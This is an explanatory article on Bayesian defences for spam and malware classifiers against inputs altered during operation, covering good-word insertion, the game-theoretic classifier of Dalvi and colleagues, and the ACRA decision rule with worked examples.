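# Bayesian protection of classifiers against manipulated inputs during operation

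## Classifiers whose inputs are altered after training

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or program files into malware and harmless software. Most classifiers learn to do this from examples labeled with the correct class. This training assumes that the items they sort in use will come from the same source as the examples. Spammers and malware writers have good reason to break that assumption. After training, they can change an item so that it still does its job but no longer resembles the examples of its class.

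The defences described here deal with altered items when they arrive. They leave training unchanged, so they are reactive defences, and they treat the unaltered item as an unknown to infer. A group of statisticians, most of them at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, has been developing them since 2018. Here, the defender is whoever runs the classifier, and the attacker is whoever alters items to mislead it.

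### Features, labels and decisions

A classifier takes as input a list of measurements of an item, called its features and written *x*. One feature of an email might be whether it contains the word "invoice". In a malware example, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes each program file by 76 yes-or-no features, such as whether the code contains a given processor instruction or calls a given system function. An item's true class is called its label and written *y*.

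From the labelled examples the classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the features. There are two ways to get there. A discriminative classifier models this probability directly, as logistic regression and most neural networks do. A generative classifier models how features arise within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and how common each class is, $p(y)$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

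$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{k} p(x \mid y_k)\,p(y_k)}$$

Most predictive systems are discriminative, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Generative models have an advantage here because they also assign a probability to the features themselves. A defender needs to know which items are common to guess what an altered item used to look like.

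The simplest generative classifier is naive Bayes. It models the features as independent within each class, so $p(x \mid y)$ is the product of the individual features' probabilities in that class. Words in real emails are not independent, but the method takes little computation. In their review *Adversarial Machine Learning* (not the NIST document of the same title), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) call a version of it a standard approach to spam detection.

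A probability is not yet a decision. For that the defender needs a utility $u(d, y)$, a number for how good it is to assign class *d* to an item whose true label is *y*. The classifier then picks the class with the highest expected utility:

$$\arg\max_{d} \sum_{y} u(d, y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

With the 0/1 utility, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this means choosing the most probable label. Other utilities change the threshold. For example, if a correct decision has utility 1, letting spam through has utility 0, and blocking a legitimate email has utility −9, the filter should block only mail whose probability of being spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent.

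### Evasion, and what it leaves alone

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives the usual division of attacks into poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and manipulates inputs during operation. Some older papers call evasion attacks "exploratory attacks". This section covers only evasion. The restriction matters because if the training data are clean, what the classifier learned about unaltered items remains true, and the defender can build on it.

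A second restriction is that the attacker alters only malicious items, so legitimate ones arrive unchanged. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) calls this an integrity attack. NIST defines the term more broadly, as any interference, including poisoning, that makes a system produce the predictions an attacker wants. The narrower definition suits spam and malware fairly well, since the sender of an honest email rarely has a reason to disguise it. Under this restriction, an attack on an unprotected classifier, which treats whatever it receives as the original, does not change the false positive rate (the share of legitimate items it flags). It does damage only by raising the false negative rate (the share of malicious items the classifier lets through).

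The classic alteration in spam is good-word insertion, in which the attacker adds words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes it as an old tactic used together with misspelling the words that give spam away. To see why it works on naive Bayes, take an email to which the filter gives a 90 percent probability of being spam, and a word that occurs in 20 percent of legitimate emails and 2 percent of spam. Adding the word divides the odds of spam by about 12, and the probability drops to 42 percent. Under the 0/1 utility, this is enough to get the email delivered. Rios Insua and colleagues (2020) reported that, on a standard spam dataset, inserting one word raised the share of spam that naive Bayes let through from 19 to 50 percent.

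Malware authors face a tighter constraint, because the altered program has to keep working. Biggio and Roli mention that attackers commonly get round this by injecting instructions that the computer will never execute. This kind of rewriting is called obfuscation. A detector that analyses the code without running it (static analysis) will register the extra instructions as features, although the program behaves exactly as before. Injecting them doesn't affect a detector that runs the program and monitors its behaviour, so the attacker needs at least a rough idea of which features the defender uses.

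### Evasion of filters in use

Both tricks are old, but deployed systems still face them. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports on a form of good-word insertion that the company calls hidden text salting and monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. Spammers add irrelevant text to an email and use the page-styling code to make it invisible to the reader. One phishing email posing as a health insurer carried a hidden line about soup recipes. Another, written in English, contained invisible French words that confused the language detection in Microsoft's mail filter.

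Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Its comparison used messages that customers had reclassified over about a month, and it counted some innocent uses of the same styling code, such as tracking pixels and layouts for small screens. Talos also sells an email filter, and it says the effect of salting on such filters is underexplored. The data are therefore good evidence that spammers consider salting worthwhile, but much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

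Malware detectors have been tested directly, though with files that researchers had altered. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports tests of altered files on VirusTotal, a service that at the time scanned each file with 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products performed well, and a few did less well. Some other engines were highly vulnerable, and files from most of the alteration tools evaded them fairly consistently.

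Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimization methods common in the research literature. This is relevant to the defences in question, which predict the attacker's move by assuming that the attacker picks the best one available.

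### The wrong conditional probability

A defender can recognize and remove some alterations. Talos recommends stripping invisible text before the message reaches the filter, which undoes the attack where this is possible. A good word added to the visible body of an email is harder to recognize as an alteration, since plenty of honest emails contain the same word. The defender then has to reason about what the email may have looked like before it was altered.

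Write *X* for the original instance, the item before any alteration, and *X′* for the observed instance, the item that reaches the classifier. The defender sees that *X′* has the value *x′*. An unprotected classifier puts this value into a model that it learned from originals, and decides by

$$\arg\max_{d} \sum_{y} u(d, y)\, p(y \mid X = x')$$

The classifier should use $p(y \mid X' = x')$, the probability of the label given that *x′* arrived, rather than $p(y \mid X = x')$, which treats *x′* as the original input. This form of the contrast comes from Víctor Gallego's thesis, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021). The two probabilities agree if nobody alters the input, but otherwise they can differ greatly, because the classifier learned how labels relate to the original features. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*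 (2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker may corrupt the input but the label still depends on the original features, which are now hidden, so a spam email is still spam after someone adds a friendly word to it.

In the earlier example, the difference changes the decision about the email. The relevant comparison is with original emails that match it in every feature except the added word. For every 900 spam and 100 legitimate emails without the word, about 18 spam and 25 legitimate emails contained it from the start, so the probability of spam is 42 percent. If spammers then add the word to one in twenty of the 900, another 45 spam emails arrive with it, for a total of 63 spam and 25 legitimate. The correct probability of spam is then 72 percent.

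In the same example, if the defender expects this attack but no spammer is using it, the filter will block 25 legitimate emails to stop 18 spam emails. A bad forecast of the attacker can do harm, as ignoring the attacker does, so much depends on where a figure like "one in twenty" comes from.

### Adversarial risk analysis

In this line of work, that figure comes from adversarial risk analysis (ARA), a method for advising one side of a conflict. ARA treats the opponent's choice as random and predicts it by simulating the opponent's decision problem. The idea goes back to a dispute about game theory. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) worked out what treating probability as a person's degree of belief implies for games. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarizes their recommendation: a player should form probabilities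 for the other players' moves and maximize expected utility given those probabilities. Whether the other players are rational, and what they want, are then questions of fact.

John Harsanyi immediately objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that this throws away the valuable information that the players are rational and expect one another to be. Users of ARA keep part of what Harsanyi wanted, since they usually assume that the opponent maximizes expected utility. But they do not assume common knowledge, under which each side knows the other's utilities and beliefs, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

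Howard Raiffa contributed the idea that the analyst advises one party and only describes the other, in work on negotiation that also appeared in 1982. Zeckhauser (2017), in *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality*, explains that Raiffa treated a negotiation as an ordinary decision under uncertainty in which the uncertain events are other people's decisions. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, turned these ideas into a framework, motivated by applications to counterterrorism and competition between companies.

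They added a procedure for estimating the probabilities of the attacker's actions. *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, illustrates it with a small example. A defender decides whether to put up a defence, and an attacker sees the choice and then decides whether to attack. The attacker's utility is 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and *u* for not attacking, so the attacker will attack if the perceived chance of success is greater than *u*. The defender knows neither the attacker's perceived chance of success nor *u*, and so describes each by a probability distribution, draws many pairs of values from the two distributions, and counts how often attacking is the better option. With the distributions that Ríos Insua and colleagues chose, the estimated probability of an attack was 92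 percent without the defence and 43 percent with it. The forecast is meant to reflect the defender's uncertainty about the attacker, but it also reflects any mistakes in those distributions.

Naveiro and colleagues extended the procedure to classification in 2018. The attacker now holds a malicious item and chooses how to alter it, weighing the gain from getting past the classifier against the effort of the alteration. The defender simulates this choice to estimate the probability that a given original would be altered into the observed instance. The defender then combines this with how common each original is, which can be estimated from the clean training data, to get a probability for each possible original and its label.

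## The game-theoretic classifier of Dalvi and colleagues

The 2018 work built on a spam-filtering method by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), published in a paper also called *Adversarial Classification*. They modelled filtering as a game between a defender and an attacker who each maximize expected utility. They assumed that the defender knows enough about the attacker to calculate exactly how the attacker would alter any given email, rather than having to forecast the alterations.

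### Costs on both sides

The defender has the utility $u(d, y)$ introduced above, and may also lose utility by measuring a feature. Measuring the words in an email takes almost no effort, so the spam experiments did not test this part of the model. The attacker gains utility when a malicious item gets through and loses some for every feature changed. For a spammer, much of this loss comes from removing sales talk, which makes the email less persuasive.

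A game theorist would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues stated that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but they considered finding one intractable in general. A defender's strategy is a rule that assigns a class to every possible item. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible items and $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. They also doubted that an equilibrium was the right target, because it assumes that the opponent plays optimally and doesn't show how to play against one who doesn't.

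Dalvi and colleagues therefore replaced the equilibrium with a short sequence of moves. The defender first trains naive Bayes on clean data, as if there were no attacker. The attacker then works out the best alteration of each malicious item against that classifier. Finally, the defender works out the best classifier against those alterations.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that each player in Dalvi and colleagues' game adapts only once. They computed all the Nash equilibria of a related game and found that the defender has to choose at random among several classifiers. The corrected classifier of Dalvi and colleagues is a fixed rule, so an attacker who learns of it can look for a way around it.

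### The cheapest disguise

Naive Bayes makes the attacker's problem manageable because each feature contributes separately to the result. Write + for malicious and − for legitimate. The logarithm of the odds that an item is malicious is then a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(+)}{p(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{p(x_i\mid +)}{p(x_i\mid -)}$$

The classifier flags the item if the odds exceed a threshold that depends on the defender's utilities:

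$$\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)} > \frac{u(-,-)-u(+,-)}{u(+,+)-u(-,+)}$$

In one version of the experiments, a correct decision had utility 1, letting spam through had utility −1 and blocking a legitimate email had utility −10. With these utilities, the classifier blocks an email only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1.

Call the distance between an item's log odds and the log of the threshold its gap. To get a flagged item through, the attacker has to lower the log odds by at least the gap, and wants the cheapest set of changes that does so:

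$$\min_{x'} \sum_i W_i(x_i, x'_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \left[\log\frac{p(x_i\mid +)}{p(x_i\mid -)} - \log\frac{p(x'_i\mid +)}{p(x'_i\mid -)}\right] \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

Here $W_i(x_i, x'_i)$ is the cost of changing feature *i* from $x_i$ to $x'_i$. The attacker makes these changes only if they cost less than the gain from getting the item past the classifier, and otherwise sends the original.

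For example, if a spam email has odds of 60 to 1 and the threshold is 5.5 to 1, the attacker has to divide the odds by about 11. The attacker can add any of three words. "Agenda" would divide the odds by 12 at a cost of 3 units, "seminar" by 4 at a cost of 1, and "thanks" by 3 at a cost of 1. The lowest-cost option is to add "seminar" and "thanks", which together divide the odds by 12 at a cost of 2.

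This is a hard problem when there are many features. It is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack in a bag under a weight limit. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log odds to a grid and built up the solution one feature at a time. The result is approximate, but a finer grid makes it as accurate as needed.

### Tracing disguised items back

In the third step the defender works out which originals would have ended up as the observed instance. The attack changes only the distribution of malicious items. Write $A(x)$ for what the attacker sends when holding the malicious item *x*. The probability that a malicious item arrives as *x′* is then the total probability of all the originals that the attacker would turn into *x′*, including *x′* itself if the attacker would leave it alone:

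$$p_A(x'\mid +) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} p(x\mid +)$$

The defender uses this in Bayes' rule in place of $p(x'\mid +)$ and picks the class with the highest expected utility, as before.

The invented counts in the table show how much this can change. They are for emails that don't contain "agenda" and differ only in the features "seminar" and "thanks".

| Words present | Legitimate | Spam before the attack | Spam after the attack |
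|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 960 | 0 |
| "Seminar" only | 4 | 60 | 0 |
| "Thanks" only | 4 | 80 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 1,105 |

The unprotected filter blocks every email that lacks one or both of the words and delivers those that have both, since their original odds were only 5 to 1. After the attack, it delivers all 1,105 spam emails and blocks 24 legitimate ones. The corrected classifier instead blocks the emails with both words and delivers the rest. Its only mistake is blocking one legitimate email.

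In a real filter, the defender can't list every possible original. Dalvi and colleagues shortened the search with two observations. The attacker makes no unnecessary changes, so if any one change in a disguised email is undone, the filter must flag it again. And if *x′* is the lowest-cost disguise for some original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for every email partway between them. The defender can therefore undo single changes first and combine only those that lead back to a possible original. In their experiments, a lower bound that counts only originals one change away worked well. In the example, this bound includes 140 of the 1,100 altered emails, more than enough to outweigh one legitimate email.

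### The spam experiments of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections of email. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The other has 642 emails about conferences and jobs and 789 spam emails.

The simulated attacker gained 20 units for each spam email delivered and had one of three ways to alter it. In the first, the attacker added words and lost 1 unit for each. In the second, the attacker lost 0.1 units per added character instead. In the third, the attacker replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, and lost 1 unit for each replacement. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam got through at each of three penalties for blocking a legitimate email.

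| Attack and classifier | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, unprotected | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, unprotected | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, corrected | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added characters, unprotected | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added characters, corrected | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Synonyms, unprotected | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms, corrected | 164 | 196 | 229 |

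Adding words got every spam message past the unprotected filter, and the correction reduced the misses to about the level without an attack. Swapping in synonyms did slightly less damage, but the correction undid less of it. The unprotected filter blocked one or two legitimate messages in each test, while the corrected filter blocked none, except one in the synonym test with the lowest penalty. As in the invented example, Dalvi and colleagues explain this improvement by noting that spammers rarely send spam unaltered, so an unaltered email that looks like spam is probably legitimate.

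These results are close to a best case for the defender, because the simulated attacker had exactly the costs, gain and algorithm that the defender assumed.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for many rounds. After each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the corrected classifier's decisions and aimed the next attack at that model. The corrected classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round. But when the attacker could add words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. Good words that spammers overuse become signs of spam, so the attacker drops them, and then they become good words again.

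### Common knowledge

Game theorists often assume common knowledge of the players' utilities and beliefs, the assumption that adversarial risk analysis drops. Dalvi and colleagues call their own version complete information. Their method needs the following:

- The attacker knows the trained classifier, including the features it uses, the probabilities it has learned and the utilities behind its threshold.
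- The defender knows what the attacker gains from a successful item and what every possible change to every feature costs.
- The defender knows that the attacker has this information and will use it to find the cheapest disguise.
- The attacker believes that the defender is unaware of the attack.

Strictly speaking, this last belief means that not everything is common knowledge, since the attacker is wrong about what the defender is doing. But the model still requires each side to know a lot about the other. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) objects that people in security try to conceal such information. Spammers don't publish their profit per delivered email, and owners of spam filters have good reason to keep the details secret.

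Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought it unlikely that each side would know the other's parameters in practice, but plausible that each could make a rough guess. They left methods for handling imprecise knowledge to future work.

A rough guess at the spammer's payoffs may not be enough. In the example, suppose the defender believes that a delivered email is worth 20 units to the spammer when it is really worth 1.5. Adding both words costs 2 units, so the spammer does not alter the 960 emails that contain neither word. The corrected classifier delivers all of them, because the defender has calculated that no spam arrives in that form. The unprotected filter would have caught these 960 and missed the other 145. The error has such a large effect because the method of Dalvi and colleagues gives each possible alteration a probability of either 0 or 1. The method of Naveiro and colleagues allows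 values in between, and reduces to the earlier method if the defender is certain about the attacker.

Strategic classification is a related setting in which people alter their features to get a favourable decision, such as acceptance by a public programme. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) proved in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that, for a broad class of cost functions, even a slightly wrong estimate of the costs can leave the classifier with trivial accuracy in the worst case. The theorem does not cover how often such cases occur. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) still assumes that people alter their features only if this changes the decision and costs less than the gain, but it treats the costs of later alterations as uncertain.

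There are still good reasons to assume common knowledge. The defender has only one attack to compute, and in the 2004 experiments the corrected classifier took less than 5 milliseconds per email. The assumption also provides a benchmark for roughly what a defender with full information could achieve. It can be cautious, too. Rios Insua and colleagues (2020) think that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders, but they accept that assuming it can be useful when the attacker moves second and has time to study the classifier.

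However, the argument from caution applies only to the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Assuming that the defender knows the attacker's costs is optimistic. Even a fully informed attacker is not always the worst case. Shao (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who don't know the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The decision-maker can make many times more mistakes than when people know the current classifier. How many times more depends on how long people remember past classifiers, or on how many different items people can alter to look the same.

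### Two partial relaxations

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. Their attacker knows the features and the penalty for changing them, and starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes. The attacker then sends test items to see how the classifier labels them, as a spammer could do with an email account behind the target filter. The attacker wants a disguise with a low penalty and can find one without reconstructing the whole classifier.

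For yes-or-no features that are all equally hard to change, the algorithm starts from the legitimate email and works back towards the spam. At each step it undoes one difference between the two, or replaces two differences with a single new one, as long as the classifier still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek proved that against any linear classifier, including naive Bayes, this produces a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test items needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

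They tested the algorithm on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against naive Bayes, when the attacker could choose from the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, the medians were 34 words changed, a cost about 10 percent above the minimum, and about 25,000 test emails. These figures exclude the 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes in which the attacker never found a useful starting point.

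Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say that an attacker who knows the domain can manage with far fewer test emails. They left open how the algorithm would perform against a filter that its owner often retrains. Their results make it reasonable to treat attackers as well informed about simple filters, but don't help the defender find out what attackers want. Later research has also modelled the uncertainty of those who alter inputs. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes several such models, including one in which people estimate the classifier by observing its behaviour.

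In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) instead made the defender uncertain about the attacker. They studied regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. The attacker wants to push the predictions towards certain targets and incurs a penalty for altering the data. In *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) explain that only the attacker in this model knows how much each item matters to the attack. The defender has a probability distribution over these weights.

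The solution is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which the defender's model has the lowest expected cost given that distribution and the attacker has a best alteration for each possible set of weights. Großhans and colleagues gave conditions under which this equilibrium is unique. Guo and colleagues noted that these conditions cover only quadratic costs and that the original algorithm was not guaranteed to converge. They extended the theory to a wider class of costs and provided algorithms with guarantees for two special cases.

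In 2018 Naveiro and colleagues knew of no other attempt to relax common knowledge in this field. But the attempt rests on Harsanyi's theory of Bayesian games, which still assumes that the players share a prior distribution and that this prior is common knowledge. The defender can therefore be uncertain about what the attacker wants, as long as the attacker knows how likely the defender considers each possibility. Rios Insua and colleagues (2020) consider this assumption unrealistic in security too.

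## The decision rule that averages over possible originals

Naveiro and colleagues do not assume a shared prior. Their defender uses only its own probabilities for what the attacker will do, and the attacker need not know these probabilities or agree with them. They named the method ACRA, for adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis. The original version handles two classes and requires a generative classifier.

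The defender needs five ingredients:

- how common each class is, $p(y)$
- how common each combination of features is within a class before any alteration, $p(x \mid y)$
- what each possible alteration *a* does to an item
- the utilities $u(d, y)$
- the probability that the attacker, holding an item with features *x* and label *y*, would choose alteration *a*, written $p(a \mid x, y)$

The first two come from clean training data, and the next two are routine in decision analysis. Only the last requires the defender to simulate the attacker's choice.

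### From the arriving item to its possible originals

The defender wants the decision with the highest expected utility, given that *x′* arrived:

$$\arg\max_{d} \sum_{y} u(d, y)\, p(y \mid X' = x')$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid X' = x')$ equals $p(y)\,p(X' = x' \mid y)$ divided by $p(X' = x')$. The divisor is the same for every decision, so the defender can drop it:

$$\arg\max_{d} \sum_{y} u(d, y)\, p(y)\, p(X' = x' \mid y)$$

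The training data don't contain $p(X' = x' \mid y)$, because it describes items after alteration. The defender therefore breaks it down by what the item may have been and what the attacker may have done to it. Write $O(x')$ for the set of possible originals, meaning every item that some available alteration would turn into *x′*. Leaving an item alone counts as an alteration here, so *x′* itself is in the set. Then

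$$p(X' = x' \mid y) = \sum_{x \in O(x')} \sum_{a} p(x' \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x, y)\, p(x \mid y)$$

The three factors, read from right to left, are in the order of events: an item of class *y* has features *x*, the attacker chooses alteration *a*, and the result is *x′*. The factor for the result does not include the label *y*, because adding the word "agenda" to a given text produces the same new text whether or not the email is spam.

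Two assumptions shorten this. The first is that alterations are deterministic, so $p(x' \mid x, a)$ is 1 if *a* turns *x* into *x′* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum over alterations then reduces to a single number for each original, the defender's probability that an attacker holding *x* would turn it into *x′*. This is the attack probability, written $p(x \to x' \mid +)$ for malicious items. The second, as before, is that the attacker leaves legitimate items alone, so $p(X' = x' \mid -)$ is just $p(X = x' \mid -)$, which the training data do supply. The rule becomes

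$$\arg\max_{d} \Big[ u(d,+)\,p(+) \sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \to x' \mid +)\, p(x \mid +) \;+\; u(d,-)\,p(-)\,p(X = x' \mid -) \Big]$$

### The threshold form

With only two possible decisions, the defender can compare the two values directly. Provided that catching a malicious item is better than letting it through, the classifier should flag *x′* if

$$\sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \to x' \mid +)\, p(x \mid +) > t$$

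where

$$t = \frac{u(-,-)-u(+,-)}{u(+,+)-u(-,+)} \cdot \frac{p(-)\,p(X = x' \mid -)}{p(+)}$$

The left side of the inequality contains everything the defender has to guess about the attacker. The threshold *t* depends only on the defender's utilities and the clean training data.

An unprotected generative classifier uses the same threshold but compares it with $p(X = x' \mid +)$. The left side of the ACRA rule differs from this by

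$$\sum_{x \ne x'} p(x \to x' \mid +)\, p(x \mid +) \;-\; \big[1 - p(x' \to x' \mid +)\big]\, p(X = x' \mid +)$$

The first term counts malicious items that the attacker turns into *x′*. The second counts malicious items that started as *x′* but that the attacker turns into something else. Protection therefore makes the classifier stricter about the forms that attackers move towards and more lenient about the forms they abandon. It can't make the classifier stricter about every form, because the probabilities of all the forms in which a malicious item might arrive still add up to 1.

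The number of terms in the sum depends on what the attacker can do. If a spammer can add at most one word, the possible originals are the email as it arrived and each version of it with one word removed. An email containing 12 of the words that the filter uses then has 13 possible originals. If the attacker can make more changes, the set soon becomes too large to list, and the defender has to sample from it. As a shortcut, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggests counting every item within a chosen distance of *x′* as a possible original. Since no term in the sum is negative, leaving out a real possibility can only lower the total, so a distance that is too short lets more malicious items through.

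### A filter with two words

Take an invented filter that checks for only two words, one typical of spam and one typical of legitimate mail. Write (1,0) for an email with the spam word alone and (1,1) for an email with both. Suppose that 40 percent of all email is spam, and that before any alteration the two forms have these probabilities:

| Original features | Probability in spam | Probability in legitimate mail |
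|---|---|---|
| (1,0), spam word only | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| (1,1), both words | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The remaining emails lack the spam word, and nobody alters them. An email with both words arrives. The unprotected filter gives it this probability of being spam:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.04}{0.13} \approx 0.31$$

Under the 0/1 utility, the filter delivers it. Now let *q* be the attack probability, the chance that a spammer holding (1,0) adds the good word. Spammers who already have both words leave their emails alone. The probability that a spam email arrives as (1,1) is then $0.1 + 0.7q$, and the probability that the email is spam is

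$$p(+ \mid X' = (1,1)) = \frac{0.04 + 0.28q}{0.13 + 0.28q}$$

With *q* = 0.5 this is 0.67, and with *q* = 1 it is 0.78. The threshold *t* is 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.225, so the filter blocks the email when $0.1 + 0.7q$ exceeds 0.225, which happens when *q* is above about 0.18. The defender doesn't need a precise forecast of *q*, because anyone who thinks that at least one in five of these spammers would add the word should block the email.

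### The cost to legitimate mail

The filter can't distinguish a disguised spam email from a legitimate one with the same two words, so it has to block both or neither. Of 1,000 emails, 440 contain the spam word, of which 320 are spam and 120 are legitimate. The table shows what happens to these 440 emails under the 0/1 utility when the defender's forecast of *q* is correct. The unprotected filter blocks 30 of the legitimate emails in every row.

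| *q* | Probability that (1,1) is spam | Spam delivered, unprotected | Spam delivered, ACRA | Legitimate blocked, ACRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 68 | 68 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 96 | 0 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 180 | 0 | 120 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 320 | 0 | 90 |

At *q* = 0.2, ACRA stops 96 more spam emails but also blocks 90 more legitimate ones. This is an improvement under the 0/1 utility, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but few people would want such a filter.

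The defender's utilities are meant to prevent this. In three of their four test settings, Naveiro and colleagues assigned a utility of 1 to a correct decision, −1 to letting spam through, and −2, −5 or −10 to blocking a legitimate email. With −2, the two-word filter blocks emails containing both words only if *q* is above 0.34, and with −5 only if it is above 0.82. With −10, the threshold is 1.24, which no probability can exceed, so the filter delivers these emails whatever the defender believes about spammers. To catch this disguise, the defender would then need a filter that uses more words.

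In the last row of the table, the number of blocked legitimate emails falls from 120 to 90. No unaltered spam remains, so ACRA delivers the 30 legitimate emails that contain the spam word alone, much as the corrected classifier of Dalvi and colleagues did. Under the 0/1 utility, ACRA starts delivering them at a *q* of about 0.89. Naveiro and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where the simulated spammer lost little by adding a word compared with what it gained.

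### Certainty as a special case

Under common knowledge, every attack probability is 0 or 1, and the sum includes an original either fully or not at all:

$$\sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \to x' \mid +)\, p(x \mid +) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} p(x \mid +)$$

The right side is Dalvi and colleagues' formula, where $A(x)$ is the attacker's best alteration of *x*. In the two-word example, the formula can give only two values, 0.31 if spammers don't add the word and 0.78 if they do.

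Suppose the defender thinks there is a 30 percent chance that all spammers holding (1,0) add the word and a 70 percent chance that none do. The attack probability is then 0.3, the probability of spam is 0.58, and the filter should block the email. A defender who assumes the more likely case, that none do, gets a spam probability of 0.31 and delivers the email.

Averaging the two answers doesn't work either. It gives 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.7 × 0.31 = 0.45, which would also mean delivering the email. This calculation wrongly leaves the 30 percent unchanged after the email has arrived. If spammers add the word, 41 percent of all email contains both words, compared with 13 percent if they don't. An email with both words is therefore evidence that they do, and raises the probability of this from 30 to 57 percent. ACRA includes this update because it averages over the attacker's possible behaviour before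 applying Bayes' rule.

A similar choice comes up when the defender is unsure about the classifier's own parameters. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* describes an offline defence and an online one. The offline defence weights each sampled parameter set's prediction equally, while the online defence gives more weight to parameters that better explain the item that arrived. The offline defence is an approximation that assumes a single new item reveals almost nothing about the parameters, which is usually reasonable after training on thousands of examples. It would be a poor assumption about an attacker the defender has never observed.

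### Attackers who also alter legitimate items

Some attackers may want legitimate items blocked, and some honest senders rewrite their emails to get past a filter. Naveiro and colleagues cover such cases by treating legitimate items in the same way as malicious ones. In the rule, the defender replaces $p(X = x' \mid -)$ with

$$\sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \to x' \mid -)\, p(x \mid -)$$

Suppose that in the two-word example half of the spammers holding (1,0) add the good word, and all honest senders holding (1,0) do the same. The probability that a legitimate email arrives with both words rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and the probability that an email with both words is spam falls from 0.67 to 0.60. The threshold now also depends on a forecast of behaviour, so the defender also has to model the decision problem of whoever alters legitimate items.

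The same substitution handles more than two classes:

$$\arg\max_{d} \sum_{y} u(d, y)\, p(y) \sum_{x \in O(x')} p(x \to x' \mid y)\, p(x \mid y)$$

The attacker's goal is less obvious here. Naveiro and colleagues mention an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong label and one who wants a label from a particular group. They also warn against the common shortcut of building a multiclass classifier out of several two-class ones, because they think an attacker could easily exploit it.

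The method can also accommodate random alterations and several attackers, though Naveiro and colleagues did not work out these cases. If a spammer uses a program that swaps words at random, for instance, the factor $p(x' \mid x, a)$ takes values between 0 and 1, and the attack probability is its average over the alterations the spammer might choose. With several attackers, the defender averages their attack probabilities, weighting each by that attacker's share of the malicious material. If half of the (1,0) spam comes from people who always add the good word and half from people who never do, *q* is 0.5.

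### A rule for any classifier

Discriminative classifiers don't supply $p(x \mid y)$, so they aren't enough on their own to compute the ACRA sum. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020) introduced a second rule for them in an extension called AB-ACRA.

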